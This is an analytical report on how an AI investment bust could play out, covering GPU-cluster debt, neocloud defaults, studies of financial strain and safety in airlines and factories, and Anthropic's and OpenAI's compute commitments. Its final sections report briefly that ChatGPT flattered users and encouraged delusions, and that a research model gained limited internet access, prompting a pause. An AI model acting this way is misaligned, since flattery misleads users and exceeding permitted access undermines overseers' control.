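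The cluster sells 20,000 × 8,760 × 0.8 GPU-hours a year, or about 140 million. The yearly loan payment is $600 million × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁵), or about $158 million, which comes to $1.13 a GPU-hour. With running costs of $0.50, the owner needs $1.63 an hour to pay its lenders and keep the machines on. At that price its own $200 million earns nothing. To earn the same 10 per cent on that money, it would need about $2.01.

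Now suppose the company defaults and someone else buys the cluster for $200 million, borrowing the whole price on the same terms.

| | First owner | Buyer after default |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid | $800 million | $200 million |
| Amount borrowed | $600 million | $200 million |
| Yearly loan payment | $158 million | $53 million |
| Debt cost per GPU-hour | $1.13 | $0.38 |
| Running cost per GPU-hour | $0.50 | $0.50 |
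| Rent needed per GPU-hour | $1.63 | $0.88 |

The buyer can charge 46 per cent less than the first owner needed to and still pay its debts. Assuming the "same terms" somewhat understates the rent the buyer needs, because used chips have fewer years left. If a lender wanted the $200 million back in three years, the buyer would need to charge about $1.07, which is still about a third below the first owner's $1.63.

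A neocloud can survive expensive credit for longer than a shortage of customers, because unsold hours raise the price it must charge by more than higher interest does. If the first owner paid 16 per cent interest, the rate investors were demanding on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, it would need $1.81 an hour, only 18 cents more. With half of the hours sold, the first owner would need about $2.31 and the buyer $1.10.

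At October's rent of $2.74, the first owner would have about $156 million a year left after paying its lenders. If rents fell by 57 per cent, as they did after 2023, the rent would be about $1.18. The cluster would then bring in $95 million a year after running costs, $63 million less than the loan payment.

A price like $200 million could follow from the same figures. An investor who wanted 10 per cent a year, and who expected rents to stay at $1.18 for three more years and the chips to be worthless after that, would pay about $236 million. An investor who expected rents to fall further would offer less. After two years of payments the lenders would still be owed $394 million, so they would lose at least 40 per cent of that.

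Gradual repayment protects the lenders from a larger loss. Feeley gives a similar example, in which a $700 million loan is secured on chips whose value has fallen from $1 billion to $430 million. He leaves out the repayments, which on the terms used here would have reduced the debt to about $459 million in two years, about $29 million more than the chips' value. His warning fits CoreWeave's unsecured bonds better, since the company repays none of their principal until they mature.

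### What happens in a default

CoreWeave says it is complying with the terms of its loans, and Cape Fear Advisors found no sign in CoreWeave's filings that any customer had terminated a contract or that lenders had blocked any cash. A default would probably start at a subsidiary or with a missed bond payment by the parent company.

The flow of money would change first. Several of the loans contain a cash trap, a clause that keeps a subsidiary's income with the subsidiary's lenders if CoreWeave seriously breaches the customer's contract. The March loan has a second trap, which takes effect if the parent company goes bankrupt. Customers could go on using the chips, but none of their payments would reach CoreWeave's headquarters to cover staff, rent or other lenders.

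Each subsidiary's lenders have first claim on its chips, and holders of the unsecured bonds have a claim only on whatever remains. The parent has also guaranteed most of the subsidiaries' loans, so a secured lender whose chips sold for less than it was owed could claim the shortfall from the parent alongside the bondholders. This helps explain why one bond can trade at 74 cents on the dollar while a loan to the same company trades near par.

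If CoreWeave itself filed for bankruptcy, American law would stop creditors from seizing its property without a judge's permission. Lenders set up the subsidiaries as separate companies partly in the hope of staying out of such a case. That might not work, because the subsidiaries need the parent's staff and buildings. A judge might well want to keep the whole business together, as American judges did with railways.

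Some loans let lenders run the equipment themselves. Musk's AI company xAI borrowed $5 billion in June 2025 on terms that allow the lenders to take over Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies until they recover their money. The lenders include investment firms such as Apollo Global Management, which are not in the business of running data centres.

McNulty doubts they would want to. A cluster that size would have about 50 GPU failures a day at Meta's rate, and a damaged chip can keep producing wrong answers without crashing, spoiling a training run that seemed to finish normally. The people who run the cluster know which racks overheat in summer and which cooling loops are unreliable, and they rarely write it down. If they leave when the company fails, the lender can sell fewer reliable hours from the same chips.

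Customers could limit that loss. Meta and Microsoft run larger clusters than CoreWeave and would want to keep the capacity they rent from it working, so they could send engineers or take over a site. Lenders to a little-known neocloud with dozens of small customers would not have that help. The advisers interviewed in Kulp (2026), *What happens if your neocloud fails?*, mostly expect an ordinary restructuring, in which the equipment stays where it is and changes owner or price. One of them warned that customers who did have to move would struggle to find capacity elsewhere.

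In the worked example, lenders have a reason to reduce the existing owner's debt rather than sell the cluster. If the cluster earns $95 million a year whoever owns it, they could accept that sum from the existing owner and keep the operators. The effect on the price of computing power would be similar to that of a sale, because an owner with less debt can also charge less.

Delay would cost everyone money, because at the pace of the 2023–2025 decline an H100's earning power drops by about 19 per cent in six months. Global Crossing took almost two years to get from bankruptcy to its new owner, and in that time the chips would lose more than half their value. If a court hurried the sale to avoid this loss, there would be less time to examine the buyer.

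### Chips, power and the likely buyers

Feeley thinks lenders are relying on the wrong part of a data centre, because Nvidia makes more chips every quarter but a site with a working power connection takes years to replace. He cites a median of 61 months between an application to connect to the American grid and the start of operation. That figure is for power plants and storage projects, and a data centre that only draws electricity might wait a longer or shorter time. Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion behind OpenAI's leases in Ohio also supports his view, since Nvidia described its purpose as securing land, power and buildings.

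If he is right, much of the value would go to landlords rather than CoreWeave's lenders, because CoreWeave rents many of its sites. If a tenant failed, the landlord would still have a powered building and could look for a better tenant, as Core Scientific did after crypto mining. CoreWeave's creditors would benefit only if a lease's rent were below current rents, in which case a buyer might pay to take over the remaining years. The chips' new owner might have to negotiate with the landlord or move thousands of servers to another site with enough power.

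How much the power is worth would depend on the kind of bust. In a credit bust like the one CoreWeave's bondholders feared in October, sites and chips would both be scarce, and a buyer would pay well for a cluster that was already running. In a demand bust, powered buildings would be half empty too, and the premium for power might disappear along with the premium for chips.

Customers are the most obvious buyers for clusters they already use. Hyperscalers and SpaceX, which has raised $40 billion to buy GPUs, could afford almost any of these clusters. Nvidia might also buy some, because it is one of CoreWeave's largest investors and has reason to stop cheap used chips from competing with its new ones.

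All of these would probably keep the chips in large clusters, with professional operators and known customers. Smaller buyers could buy equipment that the big ones didn't want, such as older chips at sites whose landlords had found a better tenant. Unless export controls prevented it, those chips could go to buyers in many countries, who might break even at a rent closer to $0.88 than to $1.63.

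## Safety in airlines, railways and factories short of money

People who fear that a bust would make AI labs careless assume that firms take less care when they are short of money. Economists have tested that assumption in other industries since the 1980s, mostly with accident records from airlines and injury records from factories. The larger studies tend to support it, but the effects are modest and some results point the other way.

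### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

The standard argument for expecting carelessness comes from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986). Courts make firms pay for harm they cause, which gives firms a reason to prevent it, but nobody can pay more than they own. In the paper's example, a person with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million of assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the utility can lose only the $100 million.

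The same limit affects spending on safety. Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of harm, and a $2 million safety system would cut the chance of one from 3 per cent to 2 per cent. The system is worth buying because it prevents $10 million of expected harm. But a firm with only $100 million would cut its own expected loss by just $1 million, so it would not buy the system. A firm would need about $200 million before the purchase made financial sense.

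This example assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers proper. If the court expects firms to have the safety system, the firm with $100 million compares the $2 million price with a 3 per cent chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $3 million, and buys the system. Shavell concludes that limited assets are less of a problem under negligence, though here a firm with less than about $67 million would still go without the system. The rule also works only if courts know what proper care is, which would be easier to judge for aircraft maintenance than for testing a new AI model.

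Insurance doesn't reliably solve the problem. If a person with $30,000 bought full cover for a $100,000 accident, 70% of the premium would go towards losses that would otherwise fall on someone else, so many people in that position won't buy it. Governments can make insurance compulsory, but *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that this tends to improve care only when insurers can see how careful their customers are. If they can't, insurance leaves the firm with even less to lose from an accident.

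### When a poor firm spends more on safety

Shavell's model treats care as effort that uses up no money, like paying attention while driving. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, found that when care costs money, a firm close to bankruptcy may take either too little or too much. A railway may spend too much on crossing gates, for example, because accident victims can no longer claim the money it spends on them.

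*A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) compares the two versions. Let *A* be the firm's assets, *x* its spending on care and *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of care. When the firm can't cover the harm, Shavell's firm chooses *x* to minimise *x + p(x)A*, while Beard's minimises *x + p(x)(A − x)*, because an accident can take only what is left after paying for care. An extra dollar of care therefore costs Beard's firm only *1 − p(x)* dollars. If that discount is large enough, the firm spends more on care than is socially optimal.

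Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm, and an $11 million measure would cut its probability from 60 to 50 per cent. The measure would prevent $10 million of expected harm, $1 million less than it costs. Three firms under strict liability would choose as follows.

| Firm's assets | Expected cost without the measure | Expected cost with it | Buys it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $30 million | $30.5 million | No |
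| $90 million | $54 million | $50.5 million | Yes |
| $200 million | $60 million | $61 million | No |

The firm with $90 million overspends because half the time the $11 million would have gone to victims anyway. But this discount equals the chance of an accident. For a disaster with a chance of one in a thousand, it is a tenth of a cent per dollar, so Beard's effect almost disappears, while Shavell's remains. Beard's argument therefore gives little reassurance about rare catastrophes.

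Neither model includes loan payments. A firm that needs the $2 million for next month's interest may skip the safety system even if the system would pay for itself within a few years. Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure.

### Airlines

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the accident rates of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their profits in the previous year. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her sample, was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents, after allowing for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes and the general trend towards safer flying. At the rates of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

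That estimate was only marginally significant, but it became larger and more precise when she compared each airline with its own average over the years. This makes it less likely that the result merely reflects good managers running airlines that are both profitable and safe, although management can also change over time.

The link was strongest at the smaller airlines, where the same rise in margin went with roughly 15 to 20 per cent fewer accidents. She found no clear link at the largest. There were too few accidents to prove that size mattered, so she also looked at incidents, hazardous events that stop short of an accident. Airlines reported about 87 of these per million departures, compared with 3 accidents. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents, but at large ones higher profits went with more reported incidents. Airlines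 report incidents themselves, and a careful airline may report more of them.

Earlier studies, including one by Devra Golbe in 1986, had found little connection between airlines' finances and their accidents. Rose attributes this to small samples. When she split her own data into ten-year periods, the link still appeared but the margin of error doubled. The GAO, the US Congress's auditor, likewise found that accidents were too rare to show statistically significant differences between similar airlines.

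Studies with more data have also produced mixed results. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to the university's news service, he found that airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 per cent by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, an accident became 7 per cent less likely. This suggests that the riskiest airline is one that can still just reach its target, perhaps because a small cut in safety spending might make the difference. *Safety, profitability and the load factor for airlines in the USA* also reports mixed results. Tests that looked only at profits and accidents found that profits did not cause accidents, but the study also found some evidence that accidents were caused by profitability and by faster growth in load factor, the share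 of seats filled.

Airlines may also behave differently before and after they file for bankruptcy. Phillips and Sertsios (2013) found that airlines in financial distress lost more baggage and arrived on time less often, but that service was better in bankruptcy than in distress. American railways followed a similar pattern between 1929 and 1940. Heavily indebted railways, especially small ones, cut maintenance of track and equipment, but bankruptcy increased maintenance at large railways by letting them stop paying interest. If AI companies behaved the same way, the dangerous period would be the months or years they spent trying to avoid bankruptcy.

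### Factories and other workplaces

Workplace injuries are far more common than plane crashes, so they allow better tests. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched American government injury records for 25,380 workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. They compared each workplace with itself in other years and allowed for changes in its industry and state. When a company's debt rose by about 22 per cent of its assets, injuries rose by 5.6 per cent the next year, and those serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5 per cent.

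Debt might have risen for some reason that also made work more dangerous, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked for events that changed companies' cash for unrelated reasons:

- a tax holiday in 2004 that let companies bring foreign profits home at a rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35
- the credit freeze of 2007 and 2008, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due then
- swings in the oil price, which changed the cash that oil companies had available for their other businesses

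In all three cases, more cash was associated with fewer injuries. The estimates imply that a large change in cash flow (one standard deviation) would change injuries by 8 to 12 per cent.

The credit freeze is the closest match to a credit bust in AI, but it is the weakest of the three tests. The companies with debts falling due differed from the comparison group in size and industry, and their injury rates were already following a different trend. The result mostly held when the researchers matched the groups on one characteristic at a time. Injuries at the exposed companies rose by only about 3 per cent relative to the others, and the 12 per cent figure comes from scaling this up to a larger loss of cash. The oil test has a weakness too, because it relied on just 19 oil companies.

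Research on other businesses mostly agrees. Cohn and Wardlaw cite evidence that trucking companies with lower share valuations had more violations at roadside inspections, and that deaths in Chinese coal mines rose with the owners' debts. Filer and Golbe (2003) found instead that American firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. Their sample was small, and they did not compare each firm with itself over time. They also counted violations found by inspectors, which miss cuts to training or supervision that break no rule.

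Lenders can add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety (2023)* found that injuries and illnesses among ordinary employees increased after companies broke a term of their loans, which gave lenders a say in how the companies ran. This was apparently because lenders pushed for lower costs. Many of the neoclouds' loans contain such terms.

Pressure can also come from the stock market. Caskey and Ozel (2017) found that injuries rose at companies that only just met or beat stock analysts' profit forecasts, which resembles Madsen's result for airlines. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2017) found that injury rates fell significantly when private equity firms bought companies, even though these buyouts usually add debt. One explanation is that the managers no longer had to satisfy the stock market every quarter.

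### Why accidents can fall in a slump

Slumps could also make railways safer. Mark Aldrich, a historian of American railway safety, writes that accident rates tended to rise in booms and fall in depressions. In a slump fewer trains shared the track, and railways hired few beginners and kept their experienced men. If trains met at random, running 30 per cent fewer of them would by itself roughly halve the number of possible collisions.

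The studies of airlines and factories can't detect this force, because they control for changes that affect a whole industry in a given year. They show that a firm short of money is less safe than its competitors, but an industry could still have fewer accidents overall while its financially weakest firms became more dangerous. Rose's earlier work on 1955 to 1986 found no effect of the airline industry's total profits on its accident rate.

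A long shortage of money may be worse for safety than a short slump. By the late 1970s, after decades of decline, several American railways were bankrupt and accidents caused by badly maintained track were increasing at an alarming rate, according to Barnekov's *Railroad Deregulation*. Track wears out slowly, so the consequences of skipped repairs can take years to appear. In 1980 Congress gave railways more freedom to set their own prices, and their finances recovered. Accidents fell from more than 11,000 in 1978 to 1,867 in 2013. *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety* credits this economic freedom more than safety rules, which it finds helped most while price controls were weakening the railways' own incentives to run safely.

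The traffic effect might protect people less in an AI bust. In a credit bust, with computing power still scarce, labs might serve fewer users, leaving fewer people able to misuse their systems. In a demand bust, people might use AI more even as labs earned less from it.

### Where AI labs differ

Shavell's argument applies to AI more directly than any of the accident statistics do. Suppose a lab's assets fall from $50 billion to $10 billion in a bust. If one of its systems then caused $20 billion of harm, the lab could pay for only half of it, whereas before the bust it could have paid for all of it. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the share it could pay would fall from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The lab had little legal incentive to prevent a catastrophe that large even when it was rich, so a bust would most weaken its incentives to prevent mid-sized harms, such as the $20 billion one.

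The statistics come from firms with stronger reasons to be careful than AI labs have. Passengers avoid airlines they think unsafe, insurers charge those airlines more, and workers in dangerous jobs can ask for higher wages. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each additional injury costs a company about $99,000 in lost value, although they warn that the figure rests on many assumptions. Someone defrauded with the help of an AI model may have no dealings with the lab that built it, and so can't charge it more or take their business elsewhere. A lab short of money might therefore cut safety spending further than a factory would.

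The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also inspects airlines. Rose suggests that large airlines' safety may have varied less with their profits because the FAA watched them more closely, or because they could raise money more easily. Smaller AI companies would find it harder to raise money, and few AI companies of any size are inspected as regularly as airlines.

Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether a lab had become less safe. Rose needed 30 years of records on 35 airlines, an agreed definition of an accident, and a count of flights to measure accidents against. There are only a handful of leading AI labs, and no comparable record covers them. AI incidents are more like the airline incidents that Rose trusted less, because the company involved often decides what to report.

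Most of these studies also measure how well firms look after the equipment and staff they already have, whereas deployment pressure affects new releases. The closest evidence is a working paper by Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2014), which found that companies with more debt were more likely to recall a product. Unlike a manufacturer with a faulty product, a lab that releases an open-weight model cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

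## Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments to buy computing power

The studies of airlines and factories measure financial strain mostly by debt and profit. Anthropic's and OpenAI's largest fixed payments are for computing power they have contracted to buy, and those payments would still be due in a bust, much like loan payments. Anthropic had to disclose its contracts in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has published no such document, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks.

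### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent about $17 billion. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) lists $8.95 billion of that spending as computing, $3.15 billion as staff and $3.17 billion as sales, marketing and partnerships. The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, mostly because notes that convert into its shares became more expensive on paper as its value rose. Parekh reports that computing cost Anthropic $2.51 for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

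Anthropic's revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $17.0 billion, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had rented $5.0 billion of computing power on short terms, at a much higher price than it pays under multi-year contracts, and had booked $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

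Anthropic's October prospectus listed at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, including at least $389.9 billion from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Chip leases brought the total to as much as $750 billion. Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the capacity.

At the end of June, Anthropic's customers had signed up for about $10.8 billion of future services, roughly 2 per cent of the value of those cloud purchases. About 80 per cent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments, and that it expected its growth rate to fall. It has been offering large customers lower prices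 for signing multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

The firmest commitments are Anthropic's minimum payments to three cloud providers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists these as $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033. If Anthropic spends less than it promised with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It has also signed some 20-year agreements for power and data-centre space, with take-or-pay terms and no cap on the fuel costs it must cover.

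### Why the published totals differ

Anthropic left the grand total blank in its October filing, so journalists calculated their own. Global Data Center Hub (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that the filing's separate measures overlap, so adding them all up counts some money twice. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, started with $417 billion of agreements and added an estimate for Google chips that Anthropic expects to use between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic gave the total in two November amendments, and the later figure was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

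| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $276 billion | Sean | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $475 billion | Kahn | All cloud purchases in the October filing |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of agreements plus the estimate for Google chips |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases plus chip leases |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | All purchase commitments and leases, 2 November |
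| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same, 10 November |

The two largest totals leave out the estimate for Google chips, $125 billion to $150 billion, which would take the sum past $1 trillion.

Figures also went out of date quickly because Anthropic kept signing contracts. In the first half of 2026, its purchase commitments grew from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion, and its signed leases that had not yet begun grew from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. After June, it committed to roughly another $245 billion in minimum payments.

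### Anthropic's cash

The payments run to 2045. About $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It then received about $91.6 billion, before fees, from its share sale in November, and another $26.0 billion from seven companies that bought shares privately (Anthropic 2026). Those companies included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which also supply its computing power or chips. If Anthropic earned nothing and paid for nothing else, the total of about $250 billion would cover its scheduled payments for computing power until about the spring of 2029.

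Paying the bills from revenue will be harder. After the first year, the payments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing. To keep that proportion, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, three times its recent rate. That is quite possible, since its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. But growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, calculated from the quarterly figures in Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, and in the November amendment.

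Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company planned for growth near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible, so that it could still pay if demand disappointed. By the following June, Anthropic's purchase commitments had grown about fivefold. Its revenue has also grown very fast, so its margin of safety may be as wide as before, but outsiders can't check this without the company's forecasts.

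### OpenAI's changing totals

In November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. Some of this cut came from counting fewer years. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that a presentation to investors that July raised the figure to $856 billion, reversing most of the rest of the cut. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) gives a lower figure of $750 billion from the same month.

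These are all forecasts of spending, but Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, added up the contracts that OpenAI and its suppliers had disclosed. He got $614 billion by 2030, with yearly spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031 (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). The largest contracts are with Oracle (about $300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion).

OpenAI depends on outside money much more than Anthropic does. It expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in through 2030, even if revenue grows about tenfold (Shilov 2026, *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*). In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its own targets for revenue and new users. According to Quartz, finance chief Sarah Friar had told colleagues that without faster growth OpenAI might be unable to pay for future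 computing contracts, and directors had begun to question Altman's pursuit of more capacity. OpenAI had also lost ground to Anthropic among programmers and businesses, and to Google among consumers (Chivers 2026, *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue*).

Six months later, some investors reduced the amount they were willing to put in, and OpenAI cut the target for its funding round from $30 billion to about $20 billion (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). In September, an insider had described OpenAI's computing power as very inadequate (鲍 and 张, in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*). OpenAI was short of computing power and finding money harder to raise, as a lab would be in a credit bust.

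OpenAI has also dropped or reshaped some projects. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand their campus in Abilene, Texas. In Ohio, OpenAI leases its sites, and Nvidia guarantees the leases.

### How binding the promises are

Some of these headline sums are effectively debts, and others were only plans. Nvidia's letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI became a purchase of $30 billion in shares (Tech Times, *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B*, 2026). A SpaceX contract that looked like three years of rent has a short notice period, according to a passage in the company's share filing that the programmer Willison (2026) highlighted on his blog.

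| Promise | Headline sum | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's letter of intent with OpenAI | $100 billion | Nvidia invested $30 billion instead |
| OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | The sum is a ceiling, so OpenAI may pay less |
| Anthropic's May 2026 contracts with SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month to May 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice |
| Anthropic's contract with Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Anthropic can cancel any stage that Microsoft has not delivered |
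| Anthropic's contract with Google | $121.3 billion | Anthropic must pay any shortfall |

The SpaceX contracts total about $45 billion over three years, but Anthropic can cancel them, so at any time it is committed to paying only about $3.75 billion. SpaceX can also cancel, and it might do so to use the chips for its own AI models.

OpenAI's commitments look less firm than Anthropic's. Moerdler notes that suppliers deliver capacity in batches and that OpenAI's costs begin on delivery, so delays and cancellations would postpone or reduce its payments. Most of the six gigawatts that OpenAI ordered from Oracle is still under development, and OpenAI has not said when it will spend the $250 billion it promised Microsoft. If a supplier could not borrow enough to finish a data centre, OpenAI would be released from its commitment but would not get the capacity.

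Suppliers might also agree to easier terms. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all own stakes in Anthropic, so they would lose money as shareholders if they pushed it into bankruptcy. A neocloud that must repay its own lenders is less able to offer easier terms, and Moerdler expects such companies to be under the most pressure once the shortage ends. Franzen reports that missing some payments could put Anthropic in default on other agreements, so it could not simply stop paying for the contracts it needed least.

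### Payments, rivals and past bets

Payments coming due put the most direct pressure on a lab to release a model. Suppose a new model would earn $1 billion a month, so two more months of testing would cost $2 billion in revenue. A lab with $250 billion in the bank would hardly notice, but a lab with $10 billion would lose the equivalent of a fifth of its reserves and be much more tempted to skip the extra testing.

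Anthropic's sales depend heavily on new releases. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. That figure overstates the revenue Anthropic would lose by delaying a release, since many customers who moved to a new model would otherwise have kept paying for the old one. Still, customers who can leave without notice may switch to a competitor with a better model.

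Anthropic's corporate structure protects it from some financial pressure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its investors' interests against a public purpose. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the directors. Outside shareholders therefore can't force the company to release a model, but suppliers can still demand payment.

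Rivals put pressure on a lab even when it has plenty of money, because customers and staff move to whoever has the best model. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to a strong competing model from OpenAI and to users' dislike of several of Anthropic's models.

A lab may also press on because it has already spent so much. This is the sunk-cost fallacy, letting money that can't be recovered affect a decision that should depend only on future costs and benefits. In 1985 the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an airline that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90 per cent complete, a competitor began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 people, 41 said they would spend the rest of the budget anyway. When the question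 mentioned no earlier spending, only 10 of 60 said they would spend the last $1 million of their research budget on such a plane.

Arkes and Blumer also tested this with real money. They sold theatre season tickets at full price or at a random discount, and people who paid the full $15 went to about 4.1 plays in the first half of the season, compared with about 3.3 for those who got a discount. The difference disappeared in the second half. In 1976, the management researcher Barry Staw had found that business students gave a failing division about $13 million of a $20 million budget if they had chosen it themselves, compared with roughly $9 million if they had not. Later experiments have not always found the effect. In a 2007 study by the economist Daniel Friedman and colleagues, people paid to search islands for treasure in a computer game, and past spending had only small and inconsistent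 effects on how long they stayed.

Staw's students are the closest match to an AI executive whose bet has gone wrong. But the sunk-cost fallacy would more likely make an executive keep building data centres, or start a larger training run, than release a model without tests. It is not a fallacy to pay a bill that a contract requires, or to use capacity the lab must pay for anyway. Under a take-or-pay contract, an extra hour of use costs the lab almost nothing, so it has good reason to offer free services, take on marginal customers or run more experiments.

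A bust would most reliably strengthen the pressure from payments. In a demand bust, both labs would take in less while their minimum payments stayed the same. A credit bust would hurt OpenAI sooner, because it needs new money every year until 2030, while Anthropic has already raised enough for several years. A bust could either increase or reduce rivalry. A credit bust might put some competitors out of business, whereas a demand bust would let new ones rent chips cheaply and undercut labs that had signed expensive contracts, much as bankrupt American railways undercut solvent ones. Bad results might make executives more attached to their past bets, but lenders and boards would be less willing to fund those bets.

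### What the labs have done so far

No leading AI lab has yet come close to running out of cash, so evidence exists only for how labs behave under milder pressure. The clearest reports of hurried safety testing date from years when investors were eager to fund OpenAI. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that staff had squeezed tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet its launch date. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers had only days to examine new models, down from months, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competition.

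Competition for users may also have affected safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT to make it less likely to flatter users or encourage delusions. That October, according to the *New York Times*, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company was under the worst competitive pressure it had known and that the safer version was not connecting with users, and set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

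The pursuit of revenue has had a clearer effect on products. Altman called advertising a last resort in 2024, but OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Anthropic sells no advertising, and Rijo found no sign in its prospectus that it plans to.

Anthropic's change to its pause commitment in February 2026 is the most disputed case. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, had committed it to pausing development if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with published safety goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them (techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*). Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told *Time* that commitments by one company no longer made sense if competitors were pressing ahead. Anthropic also said that tests for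 dangerous capabilities often gave unclear answers, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could hardly achieve the strictest safeguards alone.

The old commitment was weaker than many people remembered. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical history of the policy, notes that the 2023 version implied a pause but did not explicitly promise one, and allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if other developers would not match them. In October 2024 a second version replaced some numerical limits with vaguer ones, and the independent group SaferAI lowered its score for the company's risk management from 2.2 to 1.9. Anthropic was worth more each time it loosened the policy, so a shortage of cash can't explain the changes. But a more valuable company would also give up more revenue and market share by pausing. If so, a bust that shrank the company might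 reduce what it would lose by pausing, provided it could still pay its suppliers.

Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he notes that Anthropic would accept limits on frontier models only if the whole industry did. Companies write a prospectus to reassure investors and limit lawsuits, so its tone is weak evidence of how Anthropic would act. Better evidence may come soon. In November the company warned investors that it might "imminently" reach the point where its policy treats AI as dramatically speeding up its own research. Rijo expects this to bring extra safety rules into force, at a time when payments for computing power are rising steeply.

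Both labs have also accepted costs for safety. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In August, according to Axios, OpenAI had announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. By then it had missed its revenue targets, and its investors would soon become more cautious. So a lab with money worries can still pause work. However, OpenAI kept selling its existing models during both pauses, and because it was short of computing power, it may have found other uses for some of the idle chips. Chips freed by a pause would be worth much less in a glut.

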